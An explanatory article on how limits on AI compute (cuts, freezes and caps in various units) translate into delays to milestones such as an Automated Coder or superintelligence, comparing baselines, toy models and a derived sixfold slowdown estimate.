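# How compute limits change AI timelines when chips would otherwise keep improving

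## What are AI timelines, compute limits and chip progress?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic additions and multiplications a chip performs, or in chips of a standard type. AI has become more capable as developers have used more compute, so some researchers and policy groups propose limiting it, usually to gain time before very advanced systems arrive. The time gained depends partly on how AI works and partly on what would have happened without the limit.

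Two analysts can agree on how AI works and still report very different delays if they compare the limit with different scenarios. Suppose, for illustration, that both expect a developer under some limit to reach a given level of AI in 2040. The first compares this with a scenario in which the developer keeps today's compute permanently and reaches that level in 2036, and reports a delay of four years. The second compares it with a scenario in which compute keeps growing at its past rate and the developer reaches that level in 2031, and reports nine years. A third analyst, who also expects 2040 under the limit but thinks AI will soon help design better chips, might use 2030 for the unrestricted date and report ten years.

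### Timelines and milestones

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone. Two milestones that recur in work on compute limits come from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. An Automated Coder (AC) is AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a company trying to build general AI. The model uses a stricter definition, under which an AC, if it existed today and ran on 5 per cent of the company's compute, would get as much done as the human coders would without AI. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, where "much better" means that the gap between the AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

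Forecasters normally give a range of dates. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, gave a 10 per cent chance of an AC by mid-2027, 50 per cent by mid-2032 and 90 per cent by 2085. A delay of four or nine years is small compared with that range of almost sixty years. To isolate the delay, forecasters usually run one model twice with the same settings, once with the limit and once without, and compare the two dates.

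### What developers do with compute

R&D compute is the part of a developer's compute that goes into making better AI. Developers use it to train models, to test ideas for better algorithms in experiments that are mostly much smaller than training runs, and to run automated researchers, meaning AI systems that write code or plan experiments. Most of their remaining compute goes to serving customers.

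Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimates that OpenAI in 2024 used 40 per cent of its compute for training runs, 20 per cent for generating synthetic training data, 4 per cent for experiments, 1 per cent for research automation and 33 per cent for customers. For a leading company at the end of 2027, Dean projects 35 per cent for experiments and only 13 per cent for customers. If synthetic data counts as training, the R&D share rises from 65 per cent in 2024 to 83 per cent in 2027. Dean describes these figures as best guesses. The split matters for any limit on a company's total compute because a company with the 2024 split could have lost a tenth of its compute and taken the whole loss from the share used to serve customers.

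Compute is worth more when algorithms improve. Software efficiency is the amount of capability that a unit of compute yields, given current algorithms and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out two ways to observe it: less training compute for the same capability, or more capability for the same training compute. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly on roughly a fifth of the training compute. (A gap between two companies in one summer is of course a different thing from a yearly trend.)

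Multiplying compute by software efficiency gives effective compute, a common stand-in for capability. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy published an early and influential version of this idea, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, in which one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. A small example shows the arithmetic:

- A developer trains with 10^26 FLOP this year. Next year it has twice the compute, and its software is three times as efficient. Effective compute grows sixfold, to 6 × 10^26.
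- If a limit holds compute at 10^26 FLOP and software still improves threefold, effective compute reaches 3 × 10^26. Progress is slower, but it has not stopped.

The second line overstates the restricted developer's progress. Software improves through research effort, which combines labour and experiment compute, so a compute limit reduces research effort too. The size of the reduction depends on elasticity, the percentage change in an output for a one per cent change in an input. With an elasticity of 0.5, one per cent less experiment compute means half a per cent less research effort. A compute limit therefore slows AI through both smaller training runs and slower software progress.

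Software efficiency may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from a new algorithm as a function f(C), where the new algorithm needs only C/f(C) of compute to match what the old one achieves with C. If f(C) rises with C, an innovation that brings a large gain at the frontier brings a smaller gain to a developer with a tenth of the compute. Most models of AI progress use a single software multiplier, which can't capture this effect. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research institute Epoch AI, is one of them, and its documentation lists this as a limitation, along with the absence of data as an input.

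### Where growth in compute comes from

Chip progress is growth in computing performance per unit of chip area, cost or power. There are two common ways to break down the growth of compute, and chip progress fits into each differently.

The first follows the money. In the Full Takeoff Model,

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. Chip progress is measured in FLOP per dollar. *GATE* estimates that a dollar spent on a small purchase of Nvidia H100s, which developers used widely for training in 2024, buys roughly 10^18 FLOP a year at about $30,000 per chip. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) separates chip progress from spending. Training compute grew about fivefold a year and hardware performance per dollar about 1.4-fold, so spending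 must have grown by 5 ÷ 1.4, or 3.57-fold, a year. On that scale, chip progress accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in training compute. This growth excludes software progress, which is around threefold a year in the Epoch figures that *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses.

The second breakdown follows the silicon:

training compute = chip area produced × performance per area × share that goes to AI training.

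Dean's April 2025 forecast uses this approach and measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing performance. Dean projects that performance per area will grow 1.35-fold a year and chip production 1.65-fold, so the world's stock will grow about 2.25-fold a year. A leading company's share of that stock is projected to grow about 1.5-fold a year, so its own compute will grow about 3.4-fold. The company then decides how much of that compute to use for training.

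| Factor | Growth per year | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 1.4× | Chip progress, and changes in chip prices | *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* |
| Dollars spent | 3.57× | More production and a larger share, taken together | *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* |
| Performance per chip area | 1.35× | Chip progress | Dean |
| Chip area produced | 1.65× | Production | Dean |
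| Leading company's share | 1.5× | Distribution | Dean |

The money version suits a single buyer, who can get twice the chips for about twice the price. It works less well for the whole world because factories and suppliers cannot expand immediately, so extra demand raises the cost of each additional chip. *GATE* includes this effect explicitly. The silicon version treats the factory and the chip designer separately, which helps when a limit applies to only one of them.

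Measuring chip progress per unit of area avoids mistaking bigger chips for better ones. Dean expects Nvidia's Rubin chip to perform six times as many operations per second as the H100, but on about 2.4 times the area. Chip progress between the two is therefore about 2.5-fold, and the rest of the gain comes from putting more silicon in the package.

### Cuts, freezes and caps

Limits on compute come in three forms. A cut lowers compute at once, for example to a tenth of its current level. A freeze stops its growth. A cap sets a maximum in a stated unit, and it may have no effect for years if it is well above what developers have today. One limit can combine these, for example by cutting a developer's compute by nine tenths and then holding it there.

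A government could set a cap in operations, chips, dollars or power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives all four figures for Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. Colossus had a performance of 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second, 200,000 chips, a hardware cost of $7 billion and a power requirement of 300 megawatts. The table below uses Dean's estimates for 2023 and projections for 2027 to work out how much compute a cap of that size would allow, depending on the unit.

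| Ceiling | H100-equivalents with 2023 chips | H100-equivalents with 2027 chips | Growth under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second | 200,000 | 200,000 | none |
| 300 megawatts | 231,000 | 545,000 | 2.4× |
| $7 billion | 140,000 | 467,000 | 3.3× |
| 200,000 chips | 200,000 | 1,200,000 | 6× |

The starting figures differ because Dean's costs and power needs are averages, and the costs include ownership as well as purchase. The last column matters most. Under a limit on operations, better chips don't increase the compute a developer can use, while limits on power or dollars let it grow gradually as chips improve. A limit on the number of chips is the loosest of the four, since a developer can replace each chip with one that is both better and larger. Counting in H100-equivalents removes that loophole, because it in effect limits operations.

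A ceiling on operations can apply to speed, measured in FLOP per second, or to the total, measured in FLOP. A limit on speed alone does not limit the size of a training run, because the run can last longer. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, the utilisation that Dean assumes, Colossus would perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days and twice as many in 200. Numerical precision also matters, because the same chip performs more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones.

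Limits on hardware don't stop software from becoming more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that as chips and algorithms improve, a given capability takes less hardware, so inspectors have to monitor more compute over time or a large amount from the start.

Software improvements raise the value of every chip a developer already owns, while hardware improvements require buying new chips. *GATE* includes this difference in its equations. A freeze that forbids all new chips therefore prevents developers from benefiting from chip progress, but they can still benefit if the freeze only fixes the number of chips and allows replacements.

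### Delay and slowdown factor

Analysts report the effect of a compute limit as a delay or a slowdown factor. The delay is the number of years the limit adds to the time needed to reach a milestone. The slowdown factor is the time to the milestone under the limit divided by the time without it.

- Two years become eight: the delay is six years and the slowdown factor is 4.
- Ten years become sixteen: the delay is again six years, but the slowdown factor is 1.6.

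The slowdown factor also depends on the starting date. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. The wait grows from three years to thirteen if counted from the start of 2027, a factor of about 4.3, but from one year to eleven if counted from the start of 2029, a factor of 11. A slowdown factor therefore means little without a starting date and a milestone.

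A delay also may not outlast the agreement behind it. In *AI 2040*, the two governments pause software progress from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the scenario, estimates that compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033. This creates a compute overhang, which is compute that accumulates during a pause and could speed up AI progress if the pause ends.

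### Exogenous and endogenous chip progress

Every model of AI progress needs values for future compute. Economists call a quantity exogenous if the modeller fixes its path in advance, and endogenous if the model calculates its path from other quantities. A train timetable is exogenous to the passengers, while the length of the ticket queue is endogenous because it depends on how many of them turn up.

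Many studies treat compute as exogenous, an input set outside the model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for example, bases its forecast on OpenAI's past compute spending and the company's own projections. *GATE* calculates chip progress within the model. Hardware efficiency grows faster when society invests more in hardware research, but diminishing returns slow that growth as chips get better. The amount invested depends on how useful AI has become. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI also does part of the hardware research.

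This creates a feedback loop in which better AI leads to better chips, which lead to better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the strength of the loop depends on the product of the elasticities in it. Suppose that one per cent more AI capability improves chips by 0.5 per cent, and that one per cent better chips raise capability by 0.8 per cent. The product is 0.4, so an initial one per cent gain in capability leads to a further gain of 0.4 per cent, then 0.16 per cent, and so on towards zero. If the product were above one, each gain would be larger than the last. Cunningham and colleagues find in a back-of-the-envelope calculation that the loops in AI development as a whole are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger.

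AI's own contribution to chip progress can be modest. In Dean's projection, AI companies automate some chip design in 2027, but the average new chip that year still has only 2.4 times the H100's performance per area, compared with 2.2 times on the old trend. In the AI Futures Project's model, compute follows a preset path and AI does no hardware research. The model gives a 43 per cent probability that ASI follows an AC within three years. Lifland raised his own estimate to 60 per cent, largely because the model omits the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy.

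## Why does one compute limit yield different delays against different baselines?

The three analysts all expected 2040 under the limit and differed only in their baseline, the world without the limit. The first used a fixed-hardware baseline, the second a trend baseline, and the third an endogenous-chip baseline, in which AI speeds up chip progress. The faster compute grows in the baseline, the longer the delay an analyst reports for the same limit.

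### A toy model

This model uses round numbers for illustration and isn't a forecast. Suppose a milestone requires four orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) more effective compute than today's best AI. Software and compute each add 0.5 OOM a year, or about 3.2-fold growth. On the trend baseline, developers reach the milestone in four years. If compute stops growing, software has to supply all four OOMs, which takes eight years.

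If a government cuts compute to a tenth and freezes it there, the cut removes one order of magnitude, so software has to supply five, which takes ten years. That is a delay of six years against the trend baseline (a slowdown factor of 2.5) and two years against the fixed-hardware baseline (a factor of 1.25).

| Limit | Years to the milestone | Delay against trend baseline (4 years) | Delay against fixed-hardware baseline (8 years) |
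|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 8 | 4 years (2×) | none (1×) |
| Tenfold cut, then freeze | 10 | 6 years (2.5×) | 2 years (1.25×) |
| Tenfold cut, then growth at the old rate | 5 | 1 year (1.25×) | minus 3 years |

A freeze alone causes a delay of four years or zero, depending on the baseline. The delay is zero against the fixed-hardware baseline because that baseline is itself a freeze. The negative number in the last row is correct but useless, since compute grows in the restricted world and not in the baseline. An endogenous-chip baseline, in which AI helps improve chips, would widen the range further. If those better chips brought the unrestricted date forward to 3.5 years, the cut and freeze would cause a delay of 6.5 years, although the restricted developer would still wait ten years.

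The delay can also depend on how far away the milestone is. If it were eight OOMs away, a freeze would delay it by eight years against the trend baseline, twice as long as before. A tenfold cut followed by normal growth would still delay it by one year. The delay from a limit on growth increases the longer the limit lasts, while a one-off cut causes a fixed delay.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* finds that a slowdown delays later milestones more. It forecasts AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given reliability. If OpenAI's compute growth slows from about 2028, as the company's own projections imply, AI that completes one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability the delay is seven years, because that milestone comes later and more of the progress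 towards it falls in the slow period.

### The catch-up rule

How far behind does a cut leave a developer if compute then grows as before? Suppose that baseline compute starts at C and grows by a factor g each year, and that a cut divides compute by k without changing g. After t years the baseline world has C × g^t and the restricted world has C × g^t / k. The restricted world reaches each level of compute T years later than the baseline world, where g^T = k. Taking logarithms gives

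T = ln k / ln g.

In the toy model, T is two years but the delay is only one, because compute runs two years late while software stays on schedule and makes up half of the loss. T is an upper bound on the delay, both in the toy model and well beyond it. T years after the cut, the developer has regained its old level of compute, and from then on its compute follows the path that the baseline took from the day of the cut. Its software and models are at least as good as they were on that day, so it reaches every later milestone at most T years behind the baseline. This holds even if software progress is slow during those T years, as long as software doesn't get worse.

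The bound fails if the cut lowers g. This could happen, for example, if investors lose interest in a restricted industry or if slower AI progress slows chip design.

| Growth in compute per year | What grows at about this rate | Years behind after a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 | 1.4 |
| 3× | A round figure close to the toy model's | 2.1 |
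| 2.5× | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 |
| 1.56× | One guess for the years after an investment slowdown | 5.2 |
| 1.4× | Compute from better chips alone, at constant spending | 6.8 |

The rates of 5 and 2.5 come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of current growth rates. The two lowest come from *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, and the discussion around it. Nesov estimates that the raw compute of a frontier training system grows 3.55-fold a year, while its cost grows 2.35-fold. At that pace a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay unless AI has crossed important capability thresholds by then. Once spending levels off, only better chips would increase compute, by about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the roughly 2,000-fold growth of the six years to 2028 would then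 take another 22 years. A commenter expects somewhat faster growth, 1.56-fold a year, from 1.3-fold growth in chip production and 1.2-fold growth in chip efficiency.

A tenfold cut therefore leaves a developer 1.8 years behind on Nesov's current trend, but 6.8 years behind after spending levels off. Others also expect growth to slow. CNAS (2024), a Washington security policy think tank, called the growth in frontier training compute unsustainable, partly because it relied on rising spending. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a different reason: investors prefer to scale up in steps of perhaps tenfold and check the returns before paying for the next step, and each step takes longer to build than the last.

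### What the limit does to chip progress

The catch-up rule assumes that compute recovers at the baseline rate. Whether it does depends partly on how fast chips improve. Chip progress of 1.4-fold a year would contribute about 0.15 OOM of the toy model's yearly 0.5 OOM of compute growth, and buying more chips would contribute the other 0.35. Suppose a government cuts compute tenfold and then holds spending on it constant.

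If the limit also stops chip progress, compute stays at a tenth of its old level and the wait is ten years, as in the table. Shutting down chip research would have this effect. A ban on installing new chips would too, but only while it lasted, because once it ended developers could buy chips that had improved for years in the meantime.

If the limit doesn't slow chip progress, better chips keep adding 0.15 OOM a year and the wait falls to 7.7 years. This is likely when a limit applies to one company or one small country, since chip designers keep selling to everyone else. The restricted developer regains its old level of compute after 6.8 years, but it doesn't catch up with a baseline in which spending also grows. If compute in that baseline grows 3.55-fold a year, the developer starts 1.8 years behind and falls about nine months further behind each year.

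A limit can also slow chip progress indirectly. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* argues that chips have improved because the industry spends exponentially more on research, and that AI chip sales will fund most of the future growth in that spending. If those sales level off, efficiency gains could fall to near zero. A counter-argument in the same thread is that mobile phone sales could fund enough research to keep transistors shrinking. Nesov is unconvinced that AI spending matters so much, since it wasn't clearly a major factor in the recent past.

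Suppose phones do keep part of the progress going. Another commenter attributes the yearly 1.35-fold gain in performance per chip area mainly to denser transistors, which contribute 1.25-fold, with a further 1.1-fold from Nvidia's chip design. If transistors kept shrinking but design stood still, better chips would take 10.3 years to offset a tenfold cut, compared with 7.7 years at the full rate. In the toy model, halving chip progress raises the wait from 7.7 to 8.7 years. None of the commenters has measured how far chip research depends on AI sales, so the size of this effect is a guess. A second indirect effect is that a limit that slows AI also slows progress on the chips AI would have helped to design.

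### How the unit of a cap changes the delay

In the Colossus example, the unit used to set a cap determined how much extra compute better chips allowed. The table below adds a yearly rate for each unit and how long better chips would take to offset a tenfold cut if owners always replaced old chips with current ones.

| Unit of the cap | Compute allowed grows by | Years for better chips to offset a tenfold cut |
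|---|---|---|
| Operations or H100-equivalents | nothing | never |
| Chip area | 1.35× a year | 7.7 |
| Power | 1.4× a year | 6.8 |
| Dollars, without adjustment for inflation | 1.45× a year | 6.2 |
| Dollars, adjusted for inflation | 1.49× a year | 5.8 |
| Number of chips | about 1.57× a year | 5.1 |

The rate for chip area comes from Dean, who expects it to hold through 2027. The rate for the number of chips is the sixfold gain from the H100 to the larger Rubin chip, spread over four years.

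For power, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) gives the rate. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt new AI data centres above 20 megawatts, according to *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders unveil AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Oladimeji, 2026). By Dean's power figures, a 20-megawatt site could hold about 15,000 H100-equivalents with 2023 chips and 36,000 with 2027 chips. The bill's operative sentence, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, covers "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects". From that sentence alone, it is hard to tell whether owners could put better chips into existing buildings. If they can, compute in those buildings would keep growing.

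The rates for dollars come from Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, which divides the total performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them. It estimates that performance per dollar grows 49 per cent a year (90 per cent interval: 36 to 66 per cent), so better chips would offset a tenfold cut in spending in 4.5 to 7.5 years. Performance per dollar grew only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, so a dollar cap that began in 2023 would have allowed little growth in compute for more than a year. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. The figures use performance from specification sheets and leave out the cost of servers, buildings and electricity.

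A dollar cap also lets developers gain compute by switching to chips that deliver more per dollar. By the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, a measure that adjusts for numerical precision, while Google's TPU v6e chip delivered 3.6 × 10^12 per dollar. A developer that could switch from average chips to the TPU v6e would immediately get 2.6 times as much compute for the same money, without any chip progress. Epoch AI warns that this comparison overstates Google's advantage, because Google's chips are priced at roughly what Google pays manufacturers and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia.

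*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Nesov puts the largest runs of 2024 at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cap would cut those developers' training compute 300-fold and then freeze it. Better chips would still make the agreement harder to enforce, because it also bans groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. If performance per dollar kept growing 49 per cent a year, the same computing power would cost about $68,000 five years later, and more people could afford to break the rule.

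A limit on total operations and a limit on operations per second are separate, and the tighter one sets the delay. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Four prohibit training runs above a numerical threshold, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two proposals combine a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP with a speed limit, which is 10^20 FLOP per second in one and 10^19 in the other. At 40 per cent utilisation, a machine at the higher speed limit performs 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days. A machine at the lower limit needs almost eight years, so in that case the speed limit matters far more than the total.

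A government could also limit the share of compute that goes to R&D. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests that companies use at least 70 per cent of their compute for serving customers and 25 per cent for safety research they publish, which would leave 5 per cent for improving capabilities. Because total compute can keep growing, this limit works like the toy model's cut followed by normal growth. A company that had used 83 per cent for R&D, the share Dean projects for 2027, would face a roughly 17-fold cut. If its total compute grew 3.4-fold a year, the catch-up rule would limit the delay to 2.3 years.

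That delay is still large compared with the year and a half that the AI Futures Project uses as an example of the time between an Automated Coder and AI that dominates top human experts. With twofold growth, the bound would be about four years. The proposal would also let the government adjust the shares as it measures capabilities, and it could lower the R&D share each year to cancel out the growth in compute.

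### What the toy model leaves out

In the toy model software improves by 0.5 OOM a year whatever happens to experiment compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* instead links the two with an equation from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here A is software efficiency, E is experiment compute, and λ and β are positive constants. A larger λ means that experiments contribute more, and a larger β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. When experiment compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of software efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate. If compute growth halves, software growth eventually halves too. Under a permanent freeze, software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero. If this equation is right, the eight-year wait under a freeze is therefore too short.

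The equation treats experiment compute as the only input to research, which rules out an acceleration driven by AI researchers working on existing chips. The paper's appendix adds human labour as a second input, so growth in labour would keep some software progress going during a freeze.

Software progress depends on compute, which also changes the comparison with fixed hardware. Suppose that research with a tenth of the compute runs at 40 per cent of its normal speed, so software improves by 0.2 OOM a year instead of 0.5. The five OOMs then take 25 years, compared with eight in the fixed-hardware baseline, and the slowdown factor rises from 1.25 to about 3.1. This dependence is a large part of why one detailed estimate of the same comparison is close to sixfold.

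Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses, with low confidence, that if developers stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Developers would learn to use what they had more effectively, and results from earlier growth would still be arriving. If so, the toy model's assumption of steady software progress may be reasonable under a freeze when the milestone is only two years away.

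The toy model also deducts a full OOM from effective compute on the day of the cut, even though the developer keeps its best model. The developer can still use that model for research and may be able to train it further on the smaller budget. If it has to train each new model from scratch, the toy model's dates still hold, because after a cut and freeze, software needs two years to make up the lost OOM before a new model can match the old one. If the developer can build on the old model, it starts from a higher point and reaches the milestone sooner. The toy model overstates the delay in this respect, but its treatment of software understates it.

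### Which baseline answers which question

The fixed-hardware baseline suits governments that have already agreed to a freeze and want to know how much delay a cut would add. In the toy model, the cut adds two years. Governments deciding whether to adopt both the freeze and the cut or neither need a baseline in which compute grows, and against that baseline the delay is six years. If AI would speed up chip progress before the milestone, the endogenous-chip baseline suits this second decision better, because a trend set in advance would put the unrestricted date too late.

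Delays measured against the two kinds of baseline are consistent if the analyst tracks which step each one measures. The freeze causes a four-year delay against the trend, and the cut adds two years, for a total of six. Slowdown factors multiply, so a factor of 2 for the freeze and 1.25 for the cut give 2.5 overall. The delay attributed to each step depends on their order. If the cut comes first and growth resumes, the cut causes a one-year delay, and stopping growth afterwards adds five years. An analyst who attributes two years to the cut assumes that the freeze would have happened anyway.

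A delay measured against a trend baseline can also include delay that would have happened without the policy. The four-year delay in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* comes from slower growth in OpenAI's projected spending, not from regulation. Suppose compute growth in the toy model was going to fall to 0.25 OOM a year anyway for lack of money. The unrestricted wait would then be 5.3 years, and the cut and freeze would add 4.7 years instead of six. A one-off cut followed by growth at that slower rate would add 1.3 years instead of one, because lost compute would take longer to rebuild.

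## How much does a tenfold compute cut slow AI if hardware would otherwise stand still?

In the toy model, AI progress takes 1.25 times as long with a tenfold cut followed by a freeze as with a freeze alone. *Plan A*, a list of research questions from the AI Futures Project, estimates that a tenfold cut would slow progress by a factor of about six, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. That estimate applies to the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does most of the research that improves AI.

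This estimate compares two worlds in which compute is frozen. In the freeze-only world, compute and labour stop growing on the day AI reaches some milestone, such as an Automated Coder, and the estimate measures the time from then until a later milestone, such as ASI. In the cut world, compute falls to a tenth of its level on that same day and stays there. If the freeze-only world takes one year to get from the first milestone to the second, the cut world takes about six, so the cut adds about five years. The factor of six is relative to frozen compute, so it can't be applied directly to a forecast in which compute keeps growing.

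The estimate also assumes that the developer's compute for experiments, automated researchers and training falls by nine tenths each. A developer that could choose where to cut would probably protect the use that mattered most, which could only lower the slowdown factor.

### Why the estimate treats training as a flow

The toy model multiplied compute by software efficiency, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes as a common way to define effective compute. The AI Futures Project's original model, the Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* all apply this to the total compute that a developer has ever spent on training:

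E = C × S.

Here E is effective compute, C is cumulative training compute and S is software efficiency. The formula works well enough while compute grows smoothly, but it has trouble with a sudden cut. A cut lowers the rate at which a developer performs operations and doesn't undo the operations it has already performed. Since the formula has no term for the rate, a modeller has to express the cut through C, and there are two ways to do that:

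- Divide C by ten, as the toy model does. This overstates the slowdown, because the developer still has its best model.
- Keep C and let it grow at a tenth of the old rate. C then barely changes while S keeps rising, so capability grows at nearly the speed of software, and the cut slows progress by only about half or less. This understates the slowdown, because each new algorithm raises the value of all past training, including runs that finished years earlier.

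The sixfold estimate replaces the product with an equation for the flow of training:

dE/dt = T × S,

where T is the training compute that the developer uses per year. An algorithm now raises the value only of operations performed after its discovery. Suppose a developer has accumulated effective compute of 10^26 FLOP and its software then becomes ten times as efficient. Under the product formula, effective compute jumps to 10^27 with no further training. Under the flow equation it stays at 10^26 until the developer trains again. If the developer then performs another 10^25 FLOP, each operation counts tenfold, and effective compute doubles to 2 × 10^26.

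The flow equation treats all training as one run that never ends. But developers sometimes start again from scratch, for example to use a new architecture, and rebuilding takes far longer with a tenth of the compute. So the true slowdown is probably somewhat larger than the equation gives.

### Deriving the slowdown factor

A second equation, of the same form as the one in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describes software:

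(dS/dt) / S = R / S^b.

R is total research effort, not just experiment compute, and b, like β in the earlier equation, measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With b = 1, doubling software efficiency doubles the research effort needed to keep improving it at the same percentage rate.

Suppose a cut divides training compute by k and research effort by f. Normally f is smaller than k, because research also depends on things other than compute, such as researchers' skill.

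Capability grows at the rate g = T × S / E, so a tenfold compute cut immediately reduces its growth rate tenfold. Growth then partly recovers because better software makes each operation more valuable, which raises g until capability again grows as fast as software. Suppose that software and capability both grew by one order of magnitude (OOM) a year before the cut, and that software grows by 0.4 OOM a year afterwards. If ideas don't get harder to find, capability growth drops to 0.1 OOM a year, then climbs to 0.18 after one year, 0.27 after two and 0.34 after three, and continues rising towards 0.4.

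The derivation compares the two worlds once this recovery is over, at the same level of capability and so at different dates. At the same capability, automated researchers are equally good in both worlds, and any difference in research effort comes from compute alone. Let N be the slowdown factor. The rest takes three steps:

1. Capability and software now grow at the same rate in each world, so that rate equals T × S / E. The cut world has k times less training compute and grows N times more slowly. To have the same E, it must have k/N times as much software efficiency.
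2. Software in the cut world improves more slowly for two reasons. Research effort is f times lower, and ideas are (k/N)^b times harder to find because the developer has already found more of them. Together these give N = f × (k/N)^b.
3. Solving for N gives N = (f × k^b)^(1/(1+b)).

With k = 10, f = 2.5 and b = 1.7, k^b is about 50. Multiplying by 2.5 gives 125, and the 2.7th root of 125 is just under 6. At any given capability, the cut world has about 1.7 times the software efficiency of the freeze-only world. The loss of research effort slows software progress 2.5-fold and the harder ideas slow it another 2.4-fold, for a total slowdown of about sixfold.

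If b is very large, software hardly improves whatever researchers do, so progress depends on the amount of training and N approaches 10. If b is close to zero, software improvements are easy to find, so the developer can make up for lost training with better algorithms and N approaches f, the slowdown in research alone.

### How stable is the factor of six?

The formula relies on approximations, such as assuming that the recovery is over, but simulations with the AI Futures Project's full model, modified to treat training as a flow, support it fairly well. With median settings, the slowdown factor ranges from 5.2 to about 6, depending on the capability level at which the cut happens. If the cut and freeze come two years before an Automated Coder, while humans still do much of the research, the median slowdown factor falls to about 5.

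According to the AI Futures Project, most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress. That rate isn't in the formula, but it affects b. For software to grow steadily, research effort has to grow b times as fast as software, measured in OOMs a year. Suppose research effort has been growing by 0.8 OOM a year. If software has been growing by 0.5 OOM a year, as in the toy model, b is 1.6 and the slowdown factor is 5.9. If software has been growing by a full OOM a year, the rough figure behind the sixfold estimate, b is 0.8 and the factor is 4.6. If software has progressed faster for the same growth in research effort, ideas are easier to find, so lost compute is easier to make up for.

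Expecting an intelligence explosion also limits which values of b are plausible. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models software progress with a parameter r, which combines the rising difficulty of finding ideas with the diminishing returns from adding researchers in parallel. Once AI has taken over AI research, software progress accelerates only if r is above one. In the simplest case, AI labour grows in line with software efficiency and extra researchers bring no diminishing returns, so r is 1/b. Someone who expects acceleration for this reason should therefore use a b below one, which gives a slowdown factor below 5 when f = 2.5. Progress could still accelerate with a higher b if AI also got much better at choosing which experiments to run.

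If the elasticity of research effort to compute is constant, the formula also covers cuts of other sizes. With the values above, N is roughly k^0.78, so halving compute slows progress 1.7-fold, a fivefold cut slows it 3.5-fold and a hundredfold cut slows it 36-fold. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies the same logic to increases in compute, with a slightly lower factor of about 5 for each tenfold change. If the pause in *AI 2040* collapsed in 2033, after compute had grown a hundredfold, the intelligence explosion would go 25 times faster. If it collapsed in 2040, after another hundredfold increase, the explosion would go about 600 times faster. With a factor of 6, the speedups would be 36-fold and about 1,300-fold. Nobody has observed the elasticity staying constant over four orders of magnitude, so the later figures are much less reliable than the estimate for a single tenfold cut.

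### What a constant factor means in years

The slowdown factor applies only to the progress that remains when the cut happens. One forecaster modelled an attack that permanently removes 90 per cent of the leading developer's compute and damages the AI supply chain, using the same approach to software progress. In this model, an early attack delayed ASI by about 7.5 years, but the delay shrank to six months for attacks closer to when ASI training would have finished.

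A constant slowdown factor also adds most of its delay to the slowest part of the period. If the first half of an intelligence explosion would take twelve months on frozen hardware and the second half four, a sixfold slowdown adds 60 months to the first half and only 20 to the second. The AI Futures Project considers this a weakness of fixed limits on R&D compute because it thinks extra time is most valuable late, when the risks are higher and AI can help more with safety research.

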